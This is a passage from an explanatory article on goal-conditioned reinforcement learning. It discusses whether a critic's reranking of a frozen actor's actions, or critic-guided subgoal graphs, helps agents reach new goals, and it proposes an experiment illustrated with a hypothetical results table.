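Forked attempts could also show where an agent should ignore its critic. An experimenter could keep some attempts out of the critic's training and check whether the critic ranks the successful actions above the failed ones. At states where its ranking is no better than chance, the agent would have no reason to let the critic change the policy's action.

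### Letting the critic choose nearer goals

A critic can also help a frozen actor indirectly, by guiding which goals it receives. The agent can use the critic's distances to find a path through a graph of recorded states, as in Bagatella and Martius's method. It then gives the actor the next state on the path as a temporary goal.

An actor that reaches nearby goals but often turns the wrong way for distant ones would then receive a sequence of goals it can reach.

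If success rises, the actor already had the skills to reach the distant goal but could not select them when given that goal directly. The critic's estimates of short distances must also have been good enough to find a route. But the gain wouldn't show that the critic could rank actions for the distant goal, because the graph replaces the critic's direct estimate of that distance with a sum of shorter ones.

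A false shortcut in the graph, like the one in the folded corridor, would still send the actor into a wall.

### New states or new goals?

The goal-reaching experiments used OGBench's fixed test goals, and the researchers did not check which pairs of state and goal were missing from training. Lin and colleagues also gave their agents simplified goals that contain only the information relevant to success. In a maze, for example, the goal can be the ant's position without its joint angles. A test goal may therefore be familiar in this form even if the complete state did not appear in training.

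Reranking helped most on the puzzle, where the agent must produce particular combinations of button colours. The critic may have handled new combinations better than the actor did. Reranking could also have helped on patterns the actor had trained on, if the actor missed the critic's best actions there. The 4 × 4 puzzle has only 65,536 patterns, so a large dataset could contain many of them.

The two networks also trained on different goals. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, as with most OGBench data, the GCIQL critic trained on some random goals but the actors did not. For some new pairs of state and goal, reranking could therefore give the agent information from pairs that only the critic trained on. Reranking helped much less with the transitive critic, which trained on no random goals. This fits the explanation, but the two critics also differ in how they learn values.

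A direct test would use the same frozen actor and critic on familiar and held-out pairs, matched for distance. Suppose the results were as follows:

| Pairs of state and goal | Actor alone | With reranking | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 85% | 25% |
| Held out | 50% | 75% | 50% |

The share of failures removed accounts for the fact that an agent with 80% success has less room to improve. If reranking removed a larger share on held-out pairs, that would suggest the critic's advantage over the actor grows when the goal is new. If the shares were equal, reranking would more likely be correcting a general weakness in the actor.

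Even then, the agent might fail on held-out pairs because it reaches unfamiliar states. To check this, the experimenter could run two tests, one where the critic chooses actions only when the agent is close to states in the data, and one where it chooses only when the agent is not close to them. If the extra gain on held-out pairs appeared only in the second test, it would probably come from unfamiliar states rather than new goals.
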